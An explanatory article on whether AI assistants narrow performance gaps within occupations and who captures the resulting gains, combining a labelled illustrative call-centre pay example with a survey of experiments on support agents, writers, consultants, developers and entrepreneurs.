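# Who captures the gains when AI narrows skill gaps within an occupation

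## From output per worker to pay

Skill compression is the narrowing of performance differences between workers who do the same job. Since 2023, several experiments have found it among people who work with AI assistants. Beginners speed up a lot, while veterans speed up a little or not at all. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, with the largest improvements among the less experienced.

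These findings cover output but not pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages at the firm, how many people it wanted to employ, or the skills of those it hired. The financial gains from faster work can go to workers as higher pay, to their employers as lower labour costs, to customers as lower prices, and to the companies that supply the AI as fees.

### A call centre with invented numbers

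A call centre resolves support cases for a client company, which pays it $12 per case. A novice agent resolves 2.0 cases an hour and earns $20 an hour. An expert resolves 3.0 and earns $30. The call centre then buys an AI tool for its novices that costs $1.20 for each hour a novice works and raises a novice's output to 2.6 cases an hour. It does not buy the tool for experts because their output would stay at 3.0.

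All of these numbers are invented for illustration, though the 2.0 is realistic. The agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied resolved about two chats an hour before they got the assistant.

| Per hour of work | Novice, before | Novice, with AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Revenue at $12 a case | $24.00 | $31.20 | $36.00 |
| AI fee | none | $1.20 | none |
| Value to the firm | $24.00 | $30.00 | $36.00 |
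| Pay | $20.00 | ? | $30.00 |

A novice's hour of work used to be worth $24 to the firm and is now worth $30, which raises the question of who gets the extra $6.

Economists call the $24, and later the $30, the novice's *marginal revenue product*, which is the revenue that one more hour of a worker's labour brings the employer, after other costs such as AI fees. An agent who works faster but then waits for the next customer brings in no extra revenue. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, and 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. The value of that time to the employer depends on the tasks.

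The $30 is a marginal figure, so it holds only while the client has another case to send, as the example assumes. Suppose instead that 100 novices used to handle all 200 cases that came in each hour, and that no more will come. With the tool, 77 novices can handle them. A 78th would bring in no extra revenue, so the firm gains by employing fewer novices, saving $460 an hour in wages and paying about $92 in AI fees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that more output per worker can raise pay or employment if demand for the output grows at least as much, and can lower them if firms make the same output with fewer people.

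### Four places for the $6

Each row below the first gives the whole $6 to one party and leaves the other three where they were.

| Who gets the $6 | Novice's hourly pay | Client's price per case | AI fee per novice hour | Left to the firm per novice hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the tool) | $20 | $12 | none | $4 |
| Employer | $20 | $12 | $1.20 | $10 |
| Workers | $26 | $12 | $1.20 | $4 |
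| Client | $20 | $9.69 | $1.20 | $4 |
| AI supplier | $20 | $12 | $7.20 | $4 |

If nobody renegotiates, the employer gets the gain. The novice's wage stays at $20, the client goes on paying $12, and the firm's margin on an hour of a novice's work rises from $4 to $10. Anyone else gets a share only by acting to get one or through someone else's actions, such as a rival call centre offering novices higher pay or the client a lower price.

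*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists shorter working time, alongside higher wages, as a way for a company to share the gain with its workers. In the call centre, a novice now needs a little over six hours to handle the 16 cases that used to fill an eight-hour day.

In the client's row, a price of $9.69 a case leaves the firm exactly as well off on its novices as before the tool. But the client also pays that price for experts' cases, so the revenue from an expert's hour falls from $36 to about $29, even though the expert has never used the tool and works as well as before. The firm now earns a dollar less from that hour than it pays the expert.

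The AI supplier already takes part of the gain. The tool adds $7.20 of revenue to a novice's hour, and the firm pays $1.20 of this to the supplier as a fee, part of which covers the supplier's own costs. A supplier without rivals could charge far more, up to $7.20, at which point the firm would gain nothing from the tool. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a monopolist that sells AI to businesses and can charge two kinds of fee. A usage fee grows with use and raises the prices customers pay. An access fee is a charge for having the tool, and it keeps some firms from entering the business. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist collects through the other. The model is about AI that displaces workers, whereas the novice here keeps the job, but a monopolist could take the call centre's margin in the same way.

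### Why the worker does not simply get it

In the textbook model of a perfectly competitive labour market, the worker captures the gain. Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power* explains that a firm that cuts wages in such a market eventually loses its whole workforce to firms that pay more. Pay therefore settles at the value of what a worker produces. The novice would have earned $24 before the tool and $30 with it, as long as the client's price stayed at $12.

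Pay tends to be lower than marginal revenue product. The *markdown* is the gap between the two, as a percentage of the wage. Before the tool arrives, it is 20% for both the novice ($4 on $20) and the expert ($6 on $30). *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024), a survey of the research, puts the typical estimate between 15% and 50%, so the call centre starts near the low end. The markdown can rise without any wage being cut. If the novice's pay stays at $20 once the tool arrives, the novice's markdown rises to 50%, the top of that range.

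A firm with power over its prices as well as its wages can have a second gap. The economist Joan Robinson described such a firm in 1933, and Card (2022), in *Who Set Your Wage?*, recalls the result as a "double wedge", with prices above cost and wages below what labour brings in. If a firm must lower its price to sell more, it earns less than the full price on an extra case, because the cut also applies to all its other cases. The call centre gets $12 per case however many it handles, so only the wage gap remains.

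Whether an employer can pay less than an hour of work is worth and still keep staff depends largely on each worker's *outside option*, meaning what the worker would earn if the current job ended. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, traces employers' power over wages to their not knowing each worker's outside option. In the basic version of this theory, an employer offers everyone the same wage and loses the people who can do better elsewhere. A higher wage would keep more of them, but the employer would also have to pay it to everyone who would have stayed anyway.

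The AI tool gives the firm a reason to pay novices more. An empty novice seat used to cost it $4 an hour in lost margin. At the old wage it now costs $10, so the firm gains more by filling seats and keeping them filled. But it does not have to raise pay all the way to $30. If only this call centre has the tool, a novice is still worth $24 to rivals, so they have no reason to raise their offers. If every call centre has it, rival offers may rise, but the tool may also let in people who could not have done the job before, which could hold pay down.

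In economics, *rent* is income from a job or business above what it takes to keep the worker or owner in it. An expert paid $30 an hour who would stay for $27 receives $3 an hour in rent. The firm's extra $6 is also rent if the firm would have kept operating without it. Rent is the part of income most open to dispute because it can pass from one party to another without anyone leaving.

### How much gets through

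*Pass-through* is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. If the novice's wage rises from $20 to $23, the novice gets $3 of the $6 gain, so pass-through is 50%. If the wage rises to $25 instead, pass-through is 83% and the markdown returns to its earlier level of 20%.

Kline shows that pass-through alone is not enough to work out the markdown, so this number alone doesn't measure an employer's power. Two call centres might each pass on half of the $6. If one raises novices' pay from $20 to $23, its markdown ends up at 30%. If the other already paid the full $24 and raises it to $27, its markdown is 11%.

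Outside AI, *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) carefully measured how pay changes when a firm wins a patent and so gains a surplus of its own. Workers captured roughly 30 cents of every dollar of that surplus. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application captured about twice that share, while the wages of new entrants hardly responded. Kline, Petkova and colleagues think senior workers captured more because they were the most costly to replace.

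At 30 cents on the dollar, the novice would get $1.80 of the $6. Even that may be too high, since the patent money barely raised starting pay. The call centre's experts would not necessarily get the money instead. They can claim a share of a surplus because they are hard to replace, and a tool that brings novices close to their speed makes them easier to replace.

Makridis and Johnston, who studied US industries through 2024, found a very similar figure for AI, but it measures something else and is a poor guide to the raise that someone already in the job gets. They estimate that workers as a group received about 29 cents of each dollar of AI-driven output growth. Their estimate is based on AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, rather than on actual use. A sector one standard deviation more exposed had about 10% more output by 2024 and a 4.8% larger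 total wage bill. Since wages are around 60% of output, that equals 29 cents per additional dollar of output. But employment was also 3.9% higher, so most of the additional wage money went to additional workers, and the wage bill per worker rose by only about 1%.

### Narrower gaps and higher pay are different things

Discussions of these tools often conflate three claims: that performance gaps narrow, that pay gaps narrow, and that pay rises. In the call centre example, the first is true by assumption. An expert used to resolve 50% more cases than a novice and now resolves 15% more. This change does not determine what happens to the *experience premium*, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn beginners. That premium was 50% before the tool.

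Suppose first that the firm raises novices' pay to $25 and leaves experts' pay at $30. The expert premium falls to 20%, and no worker is worse off.

Now suppose that novices still earn $20 an hour. Before the tool, novices and experts each cost the firm $10 in pay per case. With the tool, a novice's case costs $8.15, including the fee, while an expert's still costs $10. The firm will prefer to hire novices, and experts will find it hard to keep their pay at $30. They would match the novices' cost per case at $24.46 an hour, which would reduce their premium to 22%.

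The pay gap alone doesn't show who gained, because it narrows to nearly the same degree in both cases. Novices earn $5 an hour more in the first case. In the second, no worker earns more, and experts earn $5.54 an hour less for the same work.

Pay may also hardly move. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects of more than 2% on the earnings of Danish chatbot users, many of whom reported that the tools helped them. The pay gap may even widen. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that US wages fell in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, and fell furthest in junior positions. Some people in junior positions are over 40 and hardly novices, and high exposure does not prove that anyone in the job uses AI. Still, this is the opposite of what we would predict from the experiments if pay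 simply followed output.

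## Experiments in which AI helped novices most

The idea that AI should narrow pay gaps comes from experiments that measured output. In some, people used AI in their ordinary jobs for weeks or months. In others, researchers gave people a single task and chose at random who could use AI. Random assignment makes it much easier to measure the tool's effect, but an hour's exercise may have little in common with a job. The workplace experiments involve real tasks, but managers often decide who gets the tool first, and they may pick people who were about to improve anyway.

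### A chat assistant for support agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents at work, answering technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

The company introduced its AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents on the same team got the tool at different times because each first needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave those sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users. On the average team, about 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021. Because of this staggered rollout, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare the change in an agent's output after the tool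 arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it, adjusting for time in the job.

A plain comparison of users and non-users would have overstated the effect, because the agents who got the tool were already better. They resolved 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Afterwards the users resolved 2.5. After the adjustments, the tool accounts for 0.30 extra chats an hour, which is the 15% average gain. (The 2023 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 14%, for 5,179 agents.)

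Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats that solved the problem barely changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by skill, using their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months before the tool arrived. Afterward, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Top agents took on slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were a little less satisfied. Among agents of similar skill, those in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

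New agents started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour with or without the tool. Those with it reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. These learning curves agree with the before-and-after results but are weaker evidence because they compare different people. The novice in the call-centre example goes from 2.0 cases an hour to 2.6, a gain of 30%, which is about what the less skilled agents achieved in this study.

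The company did not assign the tool at random in the main rollout, but it had run a small randomized trial with about 50 agents in August 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked data on the trial's control group, so they compared the trial's users with all the agents who did not have the tool and found a similar effect.

### Learning from the best agents

The assistant is a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further trained on customer chats. Its developer labelled recorded chats by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave chats by top performers more weight in training. The model thus learned which replies tend to come before a good outcome. During a live chat, it suggests replies and provides links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent sees these and can send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

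Much of what good agents do is hard to put into words. For example, they tend to ask more questions before offering a fix, which takes time at first but saves it later. Older software could pass on a habit like this only if someone wrote it down as a rule, whereas a model can learn it from examples.

If this is how the assistant works, the top agents gain little from it, because it suggests roughly what they would have written anyway. Whether they should be paid for supplying the examples is a question of bargaining. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation of how the assistant works in several ways.

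On average, agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions. Output rose by 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest and by nearly 25% among the fifth who followed the most. But agents chose how often to follow the suggestions, so those who followed the most may have improved more for other reasons.

System outages are better evidence of whether agents learned from the tool. During outages, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for only a month showed little improvement, and those who usually ignored its suggestions showed none, even after a long time. This pattern suggests learning, since agents who had merely been pasting in replies should have slowed down again. Outages were rare, though, and the chats during them may have been unusual, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

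The type of problem mattered as well. Chats became 15% shorter for the problems an agent had met least often and 10% shorter for the most familiar ones. Good advice adds little on a problem such as a password reset, which even a beginner knows how to handle.

Finally, the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. The textual similarity between weak and strong agents' chats, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. That increase is larger than it looks, because a strong agent's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the customer's problem also affects what an agent writes.

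Weaker agents probably gained knowledge from the tool, but it is less clear how much of it came from their best colleagues. The tool also found the right manual page and improved the agents' English, and both could help a beginner more than a veteran. To separate these causes, researchers would have to repeat the rollout with an assistant that wasn't trained on the top agents' chats.

### Writing and consulting with general chatbots

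Experiments with ordinary chatbots come close to that comparison, because ChatGPT was not specially trained on the work of the top performers in the study. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations, with financial incentives. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. On average, that group took 40% less time than the other half, and its work scored 18% higher for quality.

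The weaker writers benefited more. In their working paper's abstract, listed by the Innovation Growth Lab, Noy and Zhang explain that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort rather than adding to people's skills. Participants spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing. The support tool seems to have narrowed the gap by helping agents pick up better methods, whereas ChatGPT narrowed it by taking over the drafting, so differences in the writers' own drafting ability mattered less.

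So a tool does not have to copy top performers to narrow a gap. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) gives a more general condition: the gap between two workers can shrink a lot if the assistant is better than the weaker worker by a large enough margin, regardless of where the assistant's ability came from.

Consultants are a harder test, since even the weaker ones are highly able. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment took place in 2023 and used that June's version of GPT-4, so it is early evidence about an old model. Senior staff at the firm designed the tasks, some of which resemble those it uses to screen job applicants. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without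 AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked through 18 small tasks on developing a new product. AI users completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with it, and 5.86 with AI and the guide. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, gives the split by initial skill: quality improved by about 43% among consultants who had done worse at the start, and by 17% among the better half. (The other 373 consultants got a task that was beyond GPT-4, and AI made their answers worse. Results of that kind belong to the next section.)

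Despite this, the quality scores of consultants who used AI varied at least as much as those of consultants who did not. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically are from the average, was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with it, and 0.52 with the guide. The link between how well someone started and how well they finished seems to have weakened. An employer would still see good and bad work, but would find it harder to predict who would produce which.

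### Random access at work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) pools three randomized experiments with 4,867 software developers doing their regular jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of its developers an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks.

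That figure has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Results also varied between companies. Less experienced developers gained more, but estimates split by experience are less certain than the overall average.

In the best-known coding experiment, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a set exercise, writing a simple web server, 55.8% faster (Peng and colleagues, 2023, cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026). The field trials found smaller gains, which is not surprising because they measured a whole job, including much besides writing new code.

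*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised test in customer support, covering 5,940 agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem as often as before, perhaps because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve it.

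Ni and colleagues ranked the agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Ratings then rose most in the bottom fifth and fell in the top fifth. Chats became 5.7% shorter in the bottom fifth but did not change significantly in the top two fifths. The top agents' customers were a little more likely to come back with the same problem.

Part of the difference comes from who used the tool. At Alibaba, the bottom fifth of agents used a suggestion in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the top fifth. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, strong and weak agents followed the advice about equally often. Although Alibaba's top agents used the tool less, they did worse with it. They spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, which may be why their customers were less happy.

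The difference was even wider in sales. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liao and colleagues in which inexperienced e-commerce sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

### People with less education

All of these experiments compared people who already did the same job, so employers had selected even the weakest of them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) looked outside firms and recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. Of these, 520 had at most a high-school diploma and less than half of a course beyond high school, and 654 had completed more than half of such a course.

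Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources, work out the cause, and write a reply proposing a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge. A randomly assigned group had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated group. The more educated group's lead fell from 0.548 standard deviations without AI to 0.139 with it, a drop of about three quarters. In the chat logs, both groups got a lot of help, but more educated people wrote more detailed prompts and worked in a more orderly way, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

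Immediately after the task, everyone answered questions about it without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored slightly higher than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations. But among those who had used it, the more educated scored 0.200 standard deviations higher than the less educated, a wider gap than when both groups had the assistant. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the tool and would disappear without it. People who relied heavily on the assistant scored well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked at the problem.

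Whether novices learn from the assistant or only depend on it matters for pay, because an employer who owns the tool can take it away. Novices who have learned better methods can use them at another firm, which improves their outside option, while those who depend on the assistant can repeat their good results there only if that firm has a similar one.

### Newer models and agents

The experiment in Argentina ran in late 2025, so the pattern has held with models newer than those of 2020 and 2023, at least on a short writing task that AI does well. Other recent results fit the pattern less closely. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject, either with AI or with ordinary materials. AI raised average performance. Skill in getting useful answers from AI, sorting them and checking them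 predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little, and some may have done worse.

How much novices gain from AI may depend partly on how well they judge their own ability, since someone who wrongly thinks their own answer is better will ignore good advice. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* describes a study by Deming and others in which AI cut the gap between top and bottom performers by 34%. In a simulation where everyone judged their own ability accurately, the cut was 61%. People who had low ability and knew it gained most.

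None of the experiments above tested AI agents, which carry out a whole task rather than just suggesting the next reply or line of code. The registry entry for *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, from Harvard Business School, describes an experiment with agents at a large company, planned for February 2026. The experiment compares agents that draw on local knowledge with a centrally built agent and with Microsoft's standard Copilot. The entry gives no results.

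Agents may not have the same effect. An agent that does nearly everything could remove the gap between novice and expert, since both would deliver the agent's work. It could also open a new gap between people who can spot its mistakes and people who cannot. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality need not move in one direction as AI improves. A gap might narrow for a time and then widen.

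According to *Verified, not generated*, gaps have so far narrowed where the AI had expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output on the task was reliably good. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly reports that well-defined tasks favour the less skilled, while the more skilled tend to gain more on complex, open-ended ones. If this is right, whether the user has to judge the AI's answers matters more than how new the model is.

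### Ceilings and luck

A ceiling on test scores could make gaps seem to narrow even when AI has not helped novices more. If the best people already score near the maximum, their scores have little room to rise, so everyone else appears to catch up.

A ceiling on scores cannot explain the main result in customer support, because the number of issues resolved per hour has no maximum. Graded tasks are more prone to this problem, but Cruces and colleagues report that scores remained spread out among people with AI, and the consultants' quality scores spread out further. However, consultants completed 82% of tasks without AI and over 90% with it, so the fastest had little room left to improve.

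The other effect is regression to the mean. An agent who ranks last after an unlucky month will probably do better the next month without any help, and one who ranks first will probably do worse. The risk of mistaking these changes for an effect of AI depends on how a study sorts people.

| Study | Sorted people by | Gain in the lowest group | Gain in the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Performance in earlier months | 36% more issues an hour | No significant change |
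| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Time in the job | 0.7 more issues an hour | None |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Score on an earlier task | 43% higher quality | 17% higher quality |
| Ni and colleagues | Customer ratings in the previous four weeks | Ratings up 0.81 points | Ratings down 0.28 points |
| Cruces and colleagues | Education | 1.24 standard deviations | 0.83 standard deviations |

Grouping workers by time in the job or by whether they finished a degree avoids this problem, because neither depends on luck. Those results show the same pattern, as do the results for developers, which are grouped by experience.

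The rankings by performance need more care because luck affects them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged three months of results, which evens out some of the luck. If luck had produced the pattern, output among the top third of agents should have fallen after the tool arrived, but the raw figures show that it rose. This rules out luck as the main cause, although a general upward trend could hide a small effect of luck.

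The Alibaba figures for customer ratings are more doubtful. Agents received about 37 ratings each, on average, in the four weeks used to rank them. Individual ratings vary so much that luck would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, so the bottom fifth should have recovered somewhat without AI. A comparison with similar agents in the control group would subtract that recovery, leaving an effect smaller than the total rise. Yet the estimated effect of the tool, 0.81 points, is as large as the total rise among bottom-fifth agents who had it, from 2.18 to 2.98. Ni and colleagues do not show how ratings changed in the bottom fifth of the control group, so part of the 0.81 may be recovery from bad luck. Similarly, part of the fall in ratings at the top may be due to good luck during the ranking period. The shorter chats in the bottom fifth are better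 evidence, because the ranking did not use speed.

Something similar may have inflated the difference among consultants. The gains of 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half appear to be measured from each person's own first score. If they were measured against the control group's scores, the weaker half would have finished ahead of the stronger. Gains measured from a person's first score include any recovery from a poor first attempt. The weaker consultants probably did gain more, but by less than the reported difference.

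### What the experiments recorded about pay

The experiments provide almost no evidence about who captured the gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interviewed managers, who estimated that bonuses for speed and resolution rates made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay. The managers thought that some agents had probably earned more with the AI tool, but warned that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. The firm's potential savings are easier to estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly calculated that it could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work.

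The Alibaba results cover speed, ratings and repeat contacts, and the developer results cover completed tasks. Noy and Zhang paid people for doing well, but a payment for one writing task is weak evidence of what an employer would offer.

The experiment in Argentina did pay by results, in supermarket vouchers worth up to about $18. To keep this fair, Cruces and colleagues ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received the full amount, the middle third received half, and the bottom third received nothing. The assistant raised scores in both education groups and closed most of the gap between them, but the average payment was the same in every group because people were ranked only within their own group.

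## Where the skill gap stays or widens

In the experiments where AI helped weaker workers most, people could usually do well by accepting its suggestions. Other work requires more judgment about which problem to tackle, which advice to trust and which tasks to hand to the AI. Results for such work are much more mixed, and sometimes the strongest workers gain most.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms and cybercafes. A random half could ask questions over WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, which usually answered with three to five suggestions. The other half got a business training guide.

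On average, the adviser had no measurable effect on revenue and profit. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it made owners who had been below the median beforehand do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because in the 2024 version the loss was statistically significant and the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold.

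Stronger and weaker owners asked the adviser about much the same things, about equally often, and a model trained on their messages could not distinguish the two groups. They also received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 51% of those with it. Such changes lose money if they bring in too few new customers. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power for blackouts.

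Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to judgement. This explanation fits the evidence, but past profit is a rough measure of judgement. An owner who was short of cash or in a poor location would also have ranked low, and may have had few options besides cutting prices.

Judgement would also explain why the call-centre result was so different. When nearly all of an AI's suggestions on a task are good, weaker workers gain by following them. Anyone who follows suggestions that are nearly all bad does worse, as did the consultants whose task was beyond GPT-4. The Kenyan owners each received about two dozen suggestions of mixed value, so their results depended heavily on choosing well.

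A better tool might do some of the choosing. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving the AI more data about each business so that it can filter out generic advice.

These owners kept what they earned, so better performance raised their income. An employee with equally good judgement would still have to get an employer to pay them more.

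### Experienced programmers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has updated its early 2025 trial of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. In that trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

This trial included no beginners, though people often cite it against the claim that AI narrows skill gaps. If beginners would have gained from AI on the same tasks, a slowdown among experts would have narrowed the gap.

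The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most.

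Holding tasks back is useful only if developers can tell where AI will help. In the first trial, they overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, but they seem to have some idea of which tasks suit it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalysed the second trial, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks.

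Some experts now gain far more than this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He bases this on the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. Gains may also differ a lot between experts. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of coding sessions in January 2026 that AI made seven of its own technical staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. METR (2026) describes these figures as a soft upper limit.

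Speed can also overstate the value of AI's help, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. Value is closer than speed to marginal revenue product, and so to what an employer would pay for.

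*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that junior developers appear to benefit more. Results for senior developers vary, from declines in productivity to one study in which only experienced developers benefited.

### Directing an agent

People who work with an AI agent write less and spend more time deciding what to ask for and checking whether the result is right. This should favour experienced workers, but the evidence so far doesn't clearly show that it does.

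*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the largest workplace study. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, grew rapidly. It estimates that early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none. The increase was larger for both junior engineers and senior managers.

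Juniors gained on the middle ranks, while the most senior managers pulled further ahead of them. These comparisons by rank are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks suit the tools. Pull requests also vary in size, from small fixes to major redesigns. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers? (2026)* describes two days of tests in which an agent did not help robotics developers in industry finish more tasks, work faster or build something that worked better, except on one repetitive task. Inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in quality between code written with and without the agent was smaller on the second day, so some of the shortfall may disappear with practice.

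Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its own product, Claude Code. An AI model used each transcript to rate how well the user knew the subject. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
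| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |

These figures show a gap among people with AI, but not that AI widened it, since nobody in the data worked without the agent. A novice who could not have written the program alone gains a lot from succeeding 15% of the time. A session that goes smoothly may also make its user look more expert, which would bias the ratings.

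Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. The agent seems to have made training in coding less important, but knowledge of the problem still mattered a lot.

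### Who uses the tools

A trial that gives people access to AI measures the combined effect of how much they use it and how much it helps when they do. If experts gain little, they may not have used the tool much. In the three company trials of a coding assistant, senior developers gained 8% to 13%, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer, one of the researchers, thinks the gain was this low partly because they used the assistant less.

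Using AI more does not always bring a larger gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), by Daniotti and colleagues, found that less experienced programmers used AI more. But the gains went mainly to experienced programmers, according to Cruces and colleagues' summary of the results, which cover more than 160,000 developers.

| Study | Who used AI more | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Less experienced developers | Less experienced developers |
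| Ni and colleagues | Support agents with low ratings | Support agents with low ratings |
| *Who is using AI to code?* and later results | Less experienced programmers | Experienced programmers |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Senior engineers, slightly | Junior engineers and senior managers |
| Otis and colleagues | No clear difference | Owners of stronger businesses |

At Microsoft, colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was a better predictor than rank of whether an engineer would try it. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it as when nobody had. Peer influence may not explain all of this, since similar engineers may also work together.

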